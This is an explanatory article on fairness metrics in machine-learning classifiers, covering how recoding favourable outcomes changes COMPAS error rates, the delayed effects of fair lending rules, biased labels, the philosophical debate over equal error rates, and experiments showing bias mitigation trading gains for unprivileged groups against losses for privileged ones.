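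Long (2020) reports in *Fairness in machine learning* that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) had high-risk scores. ProPublica called these percentages false positive rates because it coded a high-risk score as "positive".

But defendants want a low score. If low risk is the favourable outcome, a qualified person is one whom police did not rearrest, and ProPublica's false positives become false negatives, meaning qualified people who were turned down. The table shows ProPublica's figures recoded in this way. The selection rates come from the formula above, using the base rates that Long reports.

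| Favourable outcome: a low-risk label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (not rearrested) | 49% | 61% |
| TPR | 55.1% | 76.5% |
| FPR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| SR | 41% | 65% |

When ProPublica's figures are recoded so that a low-risk score is the positive outcome, White defendants have higher selection, true positive and false positive rates. Someone who applied the rule that the favoured group has the higher false positive rate to the original figures would have concluded that COMPAS favoured Black defendants. Souverain and Égré recount the developers' objection that ProPublica itself had chosen the cut-off of 5. Another cut-off would change the rates, but the reader would still have to recode them.

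Many other classifiers predict something unwelcome. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of predicting which employees to fire, where a false positive means firing someone who does the job well. In Amsterdam, a model picked out welfare applications for investigation, and a false positive was an application wrongly flagged.

Swapping the positive and negative labels makes the new TPR 1 minus the old FPR, and the new FPR 1 minus the old TPR. The statistical parity and average odds differences keep their size but change sign, so readers can't tell from their absolute values which coding a study used. The equal opportunity difference changes size because it now compares the old false positive rates.

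### Whether the outcome helps people who get it by mistake

Even when "positive" means the outcome people want, a higher false positive rate shows that a group is favoured only if three further conditions hold. The outcome must benefit the people who receive it in error, the record must be right about who is unqualified, and the difference must come from how the decision-maker treats the groups rather than from who belongs to them.

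A defendant whom a judge releases by mistake has clearly gained something, and so has someone who receives a cash grant by mistake. Loans are harder to judge, because a borrower who defaults still owes the money and finds it harder to borrow again. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of this, in which each loan changes the borrower's credit score. In their simulations a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, while refused applicants keep the score they had. An applicant whose chance of repaying is ρ can therefore expect a change of

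$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)$$

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds.

The lender approves people with the best scores first. As it approves more of a group, the group's average score rises until the lender reaches applicants with a two-thirds chance of repaying. Further loans lower the average. Liu and colleagues plot the average change in score against the selection rate and call the result an outcome curve.

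A lender that maximises profit usually stops lending before the group's average outcome peaks, because a default costs it many times what it earns on a repaid loan. If that ratio is 4 to 1, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. It refuses those between 67% and 80%, whose scores would have risen on average. A fairness rule that raises the group's selection rate improves its average outcome at first. Past the peak the benefit shrinks, and eventually the group does worse than under profit maximisation, which the paper calls relative harm. At still higher selection rates, the group's average score falls below its level before any lending, which is active harm.

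Under these assumptions, extra loans raise a group's average score only if their qualified share, the fraction that goes to repayers, is above two-thirds. In the exchange, that share is only 40%. Before the exchange, the unprivileged group gains 240 × 75 − 60 × 150 = 9,000 points, or 9 per member. After the exchange, it gains 300 × 75 − 150 × 150 = 0 points, which puts it at the threshold of active harm. In variant (c), it loses 13.5 points per member.

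The exchange raises the privileged group's average credit score gain from 18 points to 20.25, even though the group receives 150 fewer loans. Avoiding 60 defaults outweighs the 75 points that each of the other 90 applicants would have gained by repaying. The privileged group therefore loses approvals but gains in credit score, and the reverse is true of the unprivileged group.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always the safer choice. Decline is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small. The lender then sets the common approval rate mainly to suit the larger group, and that rate may be far above the one at which loans help the smaller group.

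"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares lending rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity left the group about as well off as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered the average score, because the lender approved fewer people in both groups.

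The position of these zones depends on what counts as a benefit. A credit score does not measure what the borrower did with the money, and in the model a refusal does not lower the score. If a refused loan means a lost home or a failed business, the beneficial amount of lending would be higher than the curve suggests.

Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the comparison between groups. The lender would instead raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of profit. It would keep lending until it reached the peak of the curve or that limit.

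### What happens when applicants return

People whose scores have changed may apply again, and the lender then faces a population that its own decisions have altered. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy turns out better for the lender too, once each policy meets the population it has produced. Their lender minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{own loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{unfairness}$$

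On today's applicants, a higher weight λ on fairness can only leave the lender's own loss the same or increase it.

The answer depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point, where a loan costs the lender nothing on average today. If they would also cost the lender less next time, on average, after a loan than after a refusal, then lending to slightly more people like them pays off. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for every fairness weight below some positive level, some fairer policy is then at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

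That proof measures unfairness by the loss of the worse-off group, a measure named after the philosopher John Rawls. A lender that follows it never lowers any group's acceptance rate. An egalitarian measure, the difference between the groups' losses, can also lead the lender to refuse more of the advantaged group. The same conclusion then requires two more conditions. The lender must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

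The two measures gave different results in simulations with 500,000 applicants based on the same credit data. A default cost the lender five times the profit on a repaid loan and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, while a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50. With the Rawlsian measure, Valdrighi and colleagues found that fairness weights below a certain level were always a poor choice. That level was about 0.09 when repaying raised the borrower's score by 37.5 points, 0.19 when it raised it by 75 and 0.27 when it raised it by 150. At those weights, the cut-off score for Black applicants dropped from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for white applicants did not move. This raises the false positive rate only for Black applicants, and it also benefits the lender.

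With the egalitarian measure and 75 points for repaying, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. White applicants were the majority, and the lender's losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants, so the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

A lender can gain even when borrowers do not. A lender that counts only the money it makes on loans benefits when repayment makes borrowers more reliable. A lender that counts prediction errors, including refusals of people who would have repaid, can also benefit when borrowers become less reliable, because refusing them next time is then correct. To isolate this effect, Valdrighi and colleagues ran a case in which scores could only fall, by 150 points after a default. As the fairness weight increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay on average, but the error-based loss improved. The money-based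 loss never improved on its starting value.

True positive rates have a similar problem. If being refused credit makes people less creditworthy, some who were qualified will no longer be when they reapply, and refusing them again will not count as a false negative. The measured gap between groups can therefore shrink because the policy harmed people. Comparing two models on the same records avoids this problem, since the models cannot change who is qualified in those records, but comparing one model's results in two different years does not.

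### Whether the record is right

A false positive may be a correct decision if the record used to check it is wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used American algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used past healthcare costs to estimate health needs, which favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients received support. If an evaluator checked a corrected model against the same cost records, a sick Black patient selected despite low past costs would count as a false positive.

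Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show how the true rates mix in the measured ones. Suppose that mistakes in the record occur at random among a group's qualified members. Then

$$FPR_{\text{measured}}=(1-m)\cdot FPR_{\text{true}}+m\cdot TPR_{\text{true}}$$

where *m* is the share of the people recorded as unqualified who are in fact qualified. Because most classifiers select qualified people more often, such mistakes make the false positive rate look too high.

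Suppose the lender's data wrongly list 100 people in the unprivileged group as non-repayers. The group then has 500 real repayers instead of 400, and *m* is 100/600, or one-sixth. If the lender approves 60% of all real repayers, it approves 60 of those 100 people. They make up all 60 of the group's recorded false positives, so the true false positive rate is zero, while the measured rate is 0.10. The exchange also looks better, because the true base rate is 0.5 and half of the added loans therefore go to repayers, rather than the 40% recorded in the faulty data.

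This matters less when a fairness constraint can undo the damage that biased records do during training, which is possible under some conditions. Sharma and Deshpande extend a result by Blum and Stangl, in which the data for the privileged group are accurate. In the unprivileged group, only a share β<sub>p</sub> of the qualified and a share β<sub>n</sub> of the unqualified make it into the data. A share ν of the qualified people who remain are then wrongly recorded as unqualified.

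The only mistakes in the record are qualified people listed as unqualified, so everyone listed as qualified really is. They are also a random sample of the group's qualified members, so the measured true positive rate is correct even though the false positive rate is not. Requiring equal true positive rates on the biased data is therefore equivalent to requiring them on accurate data.

An unconstrained model trained on such records might refuse the entire unprivileged group. Under equal opportunity, it would then also have to refuse the privileged group's qualified members, whose records are accurate, and this would cost it too much accuracy. Let *r* be the unprivileged group's share of the population and δ the share of labels that ordinary noise makes unpredictable. The best classifier is worth keeping on the biased data if

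$$(1-r)(1-2\delta)+r\big[(1-\delta)\beta_p(1-2\nu)-\delta\beta_n\big]>0$$

and if a similar condition holds for the people it should refuse. The part with (1−*r*) is the accuracy gained by accepting the right people in the privileged group. The part with *r* is the corresponding figure for the unprivileged group, and bias can make it negative. If that group is a quarter of the population and δ is below one-third, the positive part exceeds 0.25 and the other cannot fall below −0.25. Both conditions then hold however heavily the record is biased against the group.

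When the conditions hold, the most accurate equal-opportunity classifier on the biased data is also the most accurate classifier on the true data, and finding it does not require estimating the bias. Blum and Stangl had shown that demographic parity can fail where equal opportunity succeeds. Sharma and Deshpande derive separate conditions for demographic parity.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The two groups must have equal true base rates, and the best classifier must select the same share of each. The mistakes in the records must also be random among qualified people. If loan officers had marked down everyone from certain districts, and the model also gave those districts low scores, the measured true positive rate would be too high. Evaluating the model is also a problem, because even the best possible classifier, tested on the same biased records, would appear to give many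 favourable outcomes to unqualified members of the unprivileged group.

Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that if a lender underestimates a group's credit scores, it lends to the group too little, so a fairness rule has more room to help before it does harm.

### Whether a difference shows unfair treatment

Even if the outcome is a benefit and the record is accurate, one group may have a higher false positive rate because it has a higher base rate. Long argues that unequal false positive rates are therefore not in themselves unfair.

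When a score is calibrated in each group and everyone faces the same cut-off, the group with the higher base rate tends to have the higher false positive rate. More of its members clear the cut-off, so it has more false positives as well as more true positives. It also has fewer unqualified members, so each false positive adds more to the rate. This pattern depends on the score being similarly informative about both groups, though Long presents it as a rule without exceptions. If the score predicted outcomes perfectly in the group with the higher base rate, that group's false positive rate would be zero.

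The original lender fits the usual pattern. In both groups, 80% of its approvals are correct (480 of 600 and 240 of 300), and its false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.10. It could have produced both rates by applying one cut-off to one calibrated score, treating all applicants with the same score alike.

Long's main example is a teacher who marks papers from two class sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A (10%) get a B in Section 1, compared with 4 of 10 (40%) in Section 2.

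A student in Section 2 who deserved an A might complain that their risk of wrongly getting a B was four times as high as in Section 1. Long replies that moving to Section 1 would not have helped, because the teacher would have marked the paper the same way and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. If a difference in some rate gives nobody a reason to want to be in the other group, nobody can complain that the difference is unfair. If the teacher instead marked Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, its error rate would rise to only 15%, still far below 40%, but students would have a reason to prefer Section 2.

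The teacher example treats a B as the positive label, so in the terms used here it concerns true positive rates. Long holds that similar arguments apply to both kinds of error. He also imagines a case where the positive label is favourable because officials give cash to everyone with a high COMPAS score. The false positive rate would be 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. To equalise the rates, officials would have to require a higher score from Black defendants, and so refuse some of them while paying white defendants with the same risk. Long sees no fairness reason to do this. The higher rate here does not mean that the programme favours Black defendants over white defendants with the same score.

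He proposes looking at cut-offs instead. A decision-maker who assigns a value *V* to each of the four possible results should choose the positive decision whenever the chance that it is correct exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{V_{TN}-V_{FP}}{V_{TN}-V_{FP}+V_{TP}-V_{FN}}$$

A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal has a cut-off of a 4/5 chance of repayment, as above. On this view, a procedure is unfair if it uses different risk cut-offs for two groups when errors do the same harm to their members. A procedure with miscalibrated scores can do this covertly, even if it applies the same score cut-off to both groups. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be wrong in 20% of cases for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. Different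 risk cut-offs can be justified, for instance if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, but a difference in base rates does not justify them.

#### The case for comparing people who are equally qualified

The best reply changes the numbers in the teacher example. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, imagine 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. An algorithm gives an A to 3 of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims. Each grade is right two-thirds of the time in both groups, so by that standard the algorithm treats the groups alike. Yet only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who deserved an A got one, compared with 200 of the 201 deserving Muslim students.

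Loi and colleagues propose that a decision rule is unfair if people from different social groups have unequal prospects despite being equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes. If the quality of a paper is what justifies an A, then students with equally good papers should have the same chance of one, and by this standard the algorithm fails badly. The principle requires equal error rates only when the recorded label is what justifies the outcome. With a different moral premise, it can require that a given decision be equally reliable in each group, or require neither. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) includes a proof that equalized odds matches a Rawlsian idea of equal opportunity under a similar condition, that the true label reflects a person's effort.

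The disagreement is partly about what "risk" means. Long measures a student's risk of error given what the teacher can see, while Loi and colleagues measure it given what the student deserves. Long accepts that when a decision-maker knows who is qualified and has too few places, everyone qualified should have the same chance, but he denies that this applies when the decision-maker has to guess. He could also blame the algorithm's treatment of Buddhist students on inaccuracy, which he counts as a separate ground for complaint. That seems a weak answer to the 100 Buddhist students who deserved an A and got a B, since nearly all of that inaccuracy fell on them.

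Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Weakening the calibration requirement does not remove the conflict with equalized odds either. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that even a strictly weaker condition is incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

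Long grants that error rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, the harm may compound, making each further mistake worse than the last. A gap in error rates between groups can also be a symptom of miscalibration, and is then a reason to look more closely at the procedure.

His argument has less force against comparisons of one group before and after mitigation. Base rates can explain why the original lender had false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.10, so those figures alone don't show that it favoured the privileged group. But the unprivileged group's rate rose from 0.10 to 0.25 after mitigation while its base rate stayed at 0.4, so the rise came from a change in the lender's decisions. Of the applicants the lender now approves, 87% repay in the privileged group and 67% in the unprivileged group, which suggests that it has set a lower bar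 for the unprivileged group. Long would ask what justifies the difference. Loi and colleagues would first ask whether repayment is what entitles a person to a loan. If it is, they would object that repayers in the privileged group now have the lower chance of approval.

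## Experiments on tabular data: one group rises and the other falls

The mathematics suggests that a decision-maker who wants to close a gap with little loss will usually move both groups' rates towards each other. Chen and colleagues used real records to measure each group's selection, true positive and false positive rates with and without mitigation. When a rate changed, it usually fell for the privileged group and rose for the unprivileged group, as in variant (a).

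### The design of the study

Of the eight methods Chen and colleagues chose, three are the most widely used and five come from recent research on software fairness.

- Adversarial debiasing (ADV) penalises the model during training if a second model can guess people's group from its predictions.
- Reweighting (REW) gives more weight to training records from under-represented groups.
- Equalized-odds processing (EOP) changes finished predictions until both groups have similar error rates.
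- FairSMOTE adds synthetic training records to balance groups and labels, and removes labels it identifies as biased.
- LTDD removes the parts of each feature that are associated with group membership.
- MAAT trains one model for accuracy and another for fairness, then combines their predictions.
- FairMask replaces a person's recorded group with one it predicts from their other features.
- MirrorFair trains a second model on a copy of the data with everyone's group flipped, then combines the two models' predictions.

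The five datasets cover income, crime, credit, marketing and healthcare.

| Dataset | Records | Favourable outcome | Groups defined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| Compas | 6,167 | No reoffending | Sex, race |
| German | 1,000 | Good credit | Sex, age |
| Bank | 30,488 | Customer takes out a deposit | Age |
| Mep | 15,830 | High use of healthcare | Race |

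People may not want all of these outcomes. The Bank data come from a marketing campaign, so a false positive there may be a customer who gets an unwanted sales call.

The datasets give eight pairings of dataset and attribute. Training a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network for each pairing makes 32 tasks, and another 12 tasks use two attributes at once. Chen and colleagues ran every method 20 times on each task, each time randomly splitting the records anew into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

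The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test to decide whether a rate had changed. The test ranks all 40 results, 20 with mitigation and 20 without, and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They counted a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.05.

### What happened to each group

Eight methods on 32 tasks make 256 method-task pairs. The table shows in how many of them each rate changed significantly.

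| | Privileged: rose | Privileged: no significant change | Privileged: fell | Unprivileged: rose | Unprivileged: no significant change | Unprivileged: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 19 | 104 | 133 | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| TPR | 19 | 107 | 130 | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| FPR | 17 | 122 | 117 | 156 | 93 | 7 |

If the methods had no effect, chance would produce about six significant rises and six significant falls for each group in each row. The 133 falls and 164 rises in selection rate are far more than that. All eight methods lowered each of the privileged group's rates more often than they raised it, and did the opposite for the unprivileged group. However, FairSMOTE raised the privileged group's selection rate in 8 of its 32 tasks, and adversarial debiasing lowered the unprivileged group's in 4.

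The 256 pairs are not fully independent, because they come from only five datasets and each combination of dataset and attribute appears with four models. The 20 runs also reuse the same records, so a significant result means that a change was larger than the usual differences between random splits. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in another population.

#### How large the changes were

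Chen and colleagues measured effect sizes with Cliff's delta, which compares every run with mitigation (*x*) to every run without it (*y*):

$$\delta=\frac{\text{pairs with }x>y\;-\;\text{pairs with }x<y}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Comparing each of the 20 runs on one side with each of the 20 on the other gives 400 pairs. The paper counts an effect as large if delta is at least 0.428 in either direction, which means that, if there are no ties, at least about 71% of the pairs differ in the same direction.

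Depending on the method, the privileged group's selection rate fell with a large effect size in 31% to 63% of tasks, its true positive rate in 25% to 63%, and its false positive rate in 22% to 56%. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose with a large effect size in 38% to 84% of tasks, its true positive rate in 22% to 88%, and its false positive rate in 25% to 81%.

A "large" effect here means that the runs differ consistently, not that the change affects many people. MirrorFair lowered the privileged group's selection rate by only 0.015 on average, yet the effect was large in 47% of tasks. If a model's selection rate barely varies between runs, even a tiny shift gets the highest possible delta.

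Before mitigation, the average selection rate was 0.489 for the privileged group and 0.348 for the unprivileged group. The true positive rates were 0.704 and 0.605, and the false positive rates were 0.334 and 0.229. The table shows how seven of the methods changed these averages.

| Method | SR, privileged | SR, unprivileged | TPR, privileged | TPR, unprivileged | FPR, privileged | FPR, unprivileged |
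|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | −0.026 | +0.006 | −0.049 | +0.043 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| REW | −0.043 | +0.036 | −0.058 | +0.055 | −0.043 | +0.038 |
| EOP | −0.024 | +0.044 | −0.043 | +0.025 | −0.011 | +0.057 |
| FairSMOTE | −0.026 | +0.049 | −0.035 | +0.081 | −0.035 | +0.050 |
| LTDD | −0.033 | +0.031 | −0.044 | +0.044 | −0.032 | +0.034 |
| MAAT | −0.025 | +0.031 | −0.043 | +0.035 | −0.019 | +0.035 |
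| FairMask | −0.015 | +0.014 | −0.014 | +0.015 | −0.020 | +0.016 |

Most of these average changes are a few percentage points, but changes on single tasks could be much larger. In one task, FairSMOTE cut the privileged group's true positive rate from 0.539 to 0.182, so the number of qualified people in that group who received the favourable outcome fell by about two-thirds. The method's largest increase in the unprivileged group's rate was from 0.375 to 0.685.

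#### Four groups instead of two

When two attributes matter, such as sex and race, there are four groups. Chen and colleagues ranked them by the share of members with the favourable label in the training data, so Group 1 is the most privileged. They left out LTDD because it cannot handle two attributes. They tested the other seven methods on 12 tasks, giving 84 method-task pairs.

| | SR: rose / fell | TPR: rose / fell | FPR: rose / fell |
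|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15 / 41 | 16 / 39 | 16 / 34 |
| Group 2 | 23 / 25 | 19 / 23 | 21 / 22 |
| Group 3 | 38 / 12 | 35 / 12 | 31 / 11 |
| Group 4 | 57 / 4 | 43 / 4 | 55 / 5 |

The pattern from two groups also holds for the highest- and lowest-ranked groups. MirrorFair raised all three of Group 4's rates in all 12 tasks. Adversarial debiasing raised Group 4's selection rate in only four tasks and lowered it in three.

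Group 2 lost about as often as it gained, partly because of how the gaps are measured. With four groups, each measure is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, so a group in the middle can move in either direction without affecting the score.

### Whether the trade-off is zero-sum

Chen and colleagues call the pattern a zero-sum trade-off. Strictly, this means one group's gain must equal the other's loss. The average changes in selection rate come close to this for FairMask (−0.015 for the privileged group and +0.014 for the unprivileged group) and LTDD (−0.033 and +0.031), but not for adversarial debiasing (−0.026 and +0.006) or equalized-odds processing (−0.024 and +0.044).

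With adversarial debiasing, the privileged group's loss accounted for about 81% of the reduction in the gap (0.026 out of 0.032). It accounted for about 35% with equalized-odds processing and FairSMOTE, and roughly half with the other methods in the table.

Because the groups differ in size, the overall selection rate is a better test of whether favourable outcomes merely moved from one group to the other. The experiments did not fix the total number of favourable outcomes, and MirrorFair produced more of them than the original model did, raising the overall selection rate by 0.023 on average.

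#### Whether both changes happened in the same task

Even in the loose sense, a zero-sum trade-off requires one group to lose and the other to gain in the same task. The published counts are reported separately for each group, so they give only upper and lower limits on how often this happened. FairSMOTE lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 20 of 32 tasks and raised the unprivileged group's in 24. Because 20 + 24 exceeds 32 by 12, both changes occurred together in at least 12 tasks and at most 20. Adding up these limits for all eight methods gives the following ranges.

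| Significant changes in selection rate | Fewest possible pairs | Most possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged fell and unprivileged rose | 49 | 132 |
| Unprivileged rose and privileged did not fall | 32 | 115 |
| Privileged fell and unprivileged did not rise | 1 | 84 |
| Both fell (also counted in the row above) | 0 | 8 |

An exchange therefore occurred in between 19% and 52% of the 256 pairs. In at least 32 pairs, 13 of them with MirrorFair, the unprivileged group gained without a significant loss for the other. The two groups' selection rates did not often fall together, which Chen and colleagues contrast with earlier findings on images and language. But there may be up to 84 cases of levelling down in another sense, where the privileged group lost and the other group did not gain significantly. Some of the changes that were not significant may still be small changes, so exchanges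 could be more common than these ranges suggest. Chen and colleagues have published intermediate results that anyone could use to settle the question.

#### The correlations with the gap measures

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the gap shrinks more when the groups' rates change more. They calculated the change in every rate and every gap measure for each of the 256 pairs, then computed rank correlations between the rate changes and the gap changes. Larger reductions in all three gap measures were significantly correlated with larger falls in all three of the privileged group's rates and larger rises in all three of the unprivileged group's.

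Some of this is arithmetic. As long as the privileged group stays ahead,

$$\Delta SPD=\Delta SR_P-\Delta SR_U$$

so a fall in the privileged group's selection rate reduces the gap by definition, and so does a rise in the other group's. Suppose the two groups' changes were unrelated random numbers with the same spread. The change in the gap would still have a correlation of about +0.7 with the privileged group's change and −0.7 with the unprivileged group's. A correlation between the two groups' own changes would be better evidence of an exchange, because it would show whether the unprivileged group gains most where the privileged group loses most.

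A method could close the gap by changing only one group's rate, so the privileged group's losses in about half of the pairs result from these particular methods and are not a necessary part of closing the gap.

### Differences between methods

Equalized-odds processing and FairSMOTE raised the unprivileged group's selection rate by similar amounts, 0.044 and 0.049. But FairSMOTE raised the group's true positive rate by 0.081 and its false positive rate by 0.050, while equalized-odds processing raised them by 0.025 and 0.057. FairSMOTE therefore helped the group's qualified members much more. These averages do not give the exact share of added selections that went to qualified people, because base rates differ between tasks.

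Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and 1 minus the false positive rate, so it counts qualified and unqualified people equally. By the figures above, equalized-odds processing lowered it by 0.016 in both groups. FairSMOTE raised it by about 0.016 in the unprivileged group and did not change it in the privileged group. Some of that rise may come simply from a more lenient cut-off in tasks where the original model had selected very few of the group's qualified members.

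So the same method can look like an exchange between groups if we measure selection rates, and like levelling down if we measure balanced accuracy. A likely reason is that equalized odds often requires randomisation.

This helps reconcile Chen and colleagues with Tomar, who described equalized-odds cut-offs on census data as levelling down. The loss there was much larger, with balanced accuracy falling by 5.7 percentage points in the population and by 3.2 points in the worst-served group. One selection rule in Tomar's test audit excludes any method that loses more than one percentage point of accuracy. The equalized-odds cut-offs stayed within that limit in only 1.7% of the cases where they reduced a race or sex gap by at least one point.

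*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn universities about students at risk, reports a more extreme version of the same pattern. Here, a positive prediction means that a student is on track. One post-processing method closed the gap in true positive rates between men and women only by raising false positive rates, from 0.561 to 0.837 among women. These false positives harm struggling students, who get no outreach when the model marks them as on track. Another method brought all groups' positive rates to between 0.47 and 0.50 but sharply cut the true positive rate of every group whose base rate was far from that range.

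#### When the gap reverses

In the study by Chen and colleagues, reweighting and FairSMOTE both gave the unprivileged group a higher average true positive rate than the privileged group. The rate was originally 0.704 for the privileged group and 0.605 for the unprivileged group. Reweighting changed these to 0.646 and 0.661, and FairSMOTE changed them to 0.669 and 0.687.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows larger reversals. It gradually tightened a limit on the difference between men's and women's selection rates and tested the models on deliberately distorted inputs. For logistic regression, men's true positive rate started 17.3 percentage points above women's and ended 3 points below it. For a small neural network, it went from 8.7 points above to 8.7 points below. The absolute gap for that network was therefore unchanged, even though the advantage had shifted from qualified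 men to qualified women.

### Evidence from stacked methods

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) saw signs of the same pattern in *Cascaded Debiasing*, three years before Chen and colleagues. They studied what happens when a developer applies several mitigation methods in sequence, for example by repairing the data, then training a constrained model and finally adjusting its predictions. They tested 9 single methods and 50 combinations on the Adult, German, Compas and Bank datasets, using logistic regression throughout and averaging each result over three random splits.

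Without mitigation, the model selected 34% of the unprivileged group, 12 percentage points below the privileged group's rate. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose steadily as the number of mitigation methods increased, reaching 44% with three. The privileged group's rate fell slightly with one or two methods but rose by 4 points with three. The gap was smallest, at 5 points, with two methods.

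With three methods, both groups gained on average. The selection rate for the whole population rose by 7 points, compared with 1 point for single methods and 2 points for pairs. Ghai and colleagues warn against adding a third method where the number of favourable outcomes is fixed, as in hiring.

With these gains, the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, fell from 69% to 61% in the privileged group and from 63% to 49% in the unprivileged group. By this measure, predictions worsened more for the unprivileged group, even though its members received more favourable outcomes.

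A method was also more likely to increase wrongful refusals in the privileged group than in the unprivileged group, and the reverse was true of mistaken approvals. Both tendencies became stronger as developers combined more methods.

Averages can hide differences between methods, so Ghai and colleagues looked more closely at the Adult data. Thirteen of the methods and combinations reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of qualified people refused, or 1 minus the true positive rate). Three of them lowered the rate for both sexes, and five lowered it for women but raised it for men. The other five raised it for at least one sex. Because women started with the higher rate, these five can have narrowed the gap only by levelling down, which here means raising the men's rate without lowering the women's. A developer who looked only at the gap would have counted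 all thirteen as successes.

Whether a wrongful refusal in these data is a real loss depends partly on how accurate the labels are. Ghai and colleagues say that if the aim is to fit the recorded outcomes, many of the methods do harm because they increase errors. But if past discrimination has distorted the records, they say, the lost accuracy matters less, and more equal selection rates may be worth having for their own sake.

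### Later work on the same kind of data

In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested a new method, Correlation Tuning, on ten tasks with six kinds of model. The method changes the recorded group from privileged to unprivileged in some training records that have the favourable label. This weakens the link between group and outcome without altering the other features. Two versions of the method raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 17% and 15% relative to its original level, and cut the three gap measures by 41% to 58%.

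The results table gives the true positive rate only for the unprivileged group, but we can often recover the privileged group's rate by adding or subtracting the gap between the two. For logistic regression on the Adult data, one version of the method doubled women's true positive rate from 0.18 to 0.36 and reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.02. Men's rate must therefore have been about 0.45 before and between 0.34 and 0.38 afterwards. Women gained 18 percentage points and men lost between 7 and 11.

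The same calculation gives a different result for race. The rate for non-white people rose from 0.30 to 0.42, while the gap shrank from 0.12 to 0.03. White people's rate was about 0.42 before and between 0.39 and 0.45 afterwards, so it may not have fallen. The dataset, model and method were the same, which suggests that whether the privileged group loses depends on the groups as well as the method.

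The average gains that Xiao and colleagues report should be interpreted with care because they include a dataset of credit card customers. The paper lists "no default" as the favourable outcome. But 78% of the customers did not default, and logistic regression had a true positive rate of about 0.20 on these data with an accuracy of 0.81. These figures are compatible only if the positive label is default. A higher true positive rate would then mean that the model identifies more of the customers who default, which does not benefit them.

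#### Language models as classifiers

Some developers now use large language models to make predictions from tabular data. They turn each record into a sentence and add a few labelled examples. To make the predictions fairer, they may take half the examples from each group or show only unprivileged people with favourable labels.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such techniques with eight conventional mitigation methods on six tasks from the Adult, Compas and credit card data. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On average, the conventional methods had gap measures 48% to 60% lower and accuracy 11% higher. The overall result on the Adult data was the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5. Fine-tuning on the full training set helped, but did not make the LLMs significantly fairer than the conventional methods.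 All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Earlier studies reported more favourable results for language models. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. When they used random samples of the Adult data instead, the average statistical parity difference rose by 138%, the equal opportunity difference by 50% and the average odds difference by 36%.

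Statistical parity is so sensitive to this choice because of how the selection rate is calculated. If half of each group is qualified, each group's selection rate is the plain average of its true positive and false positive rates. Any difference caused by unequal base rates disappears, and the statistical parity difference equals the average odds difference. The true positive rate should not depend on how many qualified people the test includes, so part of the increase in the equal opportunity difference may be noise. A random sample of 512 people from the Adult data contains few women with high incomes, so their measured true positive rate varies a good deal, and taking absolute values turns that variation into a larger average gap.

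The gaps reported for language models can be very large, and it is especially hard to tell from them who gained. On the Compas data, GPT-4o mini with no examples had a difference of 0.778 between the racial groups' true positive rates. Among the techniques that used only favourable examples from the unprivileged group, the most effective reduced this difference to 0.185. At least one group's rate must have changed by about 0.30 or more, but defendants who did not reoffend could have received many more low-risk labels in the unprivileged group or far fewer in the privileged group.

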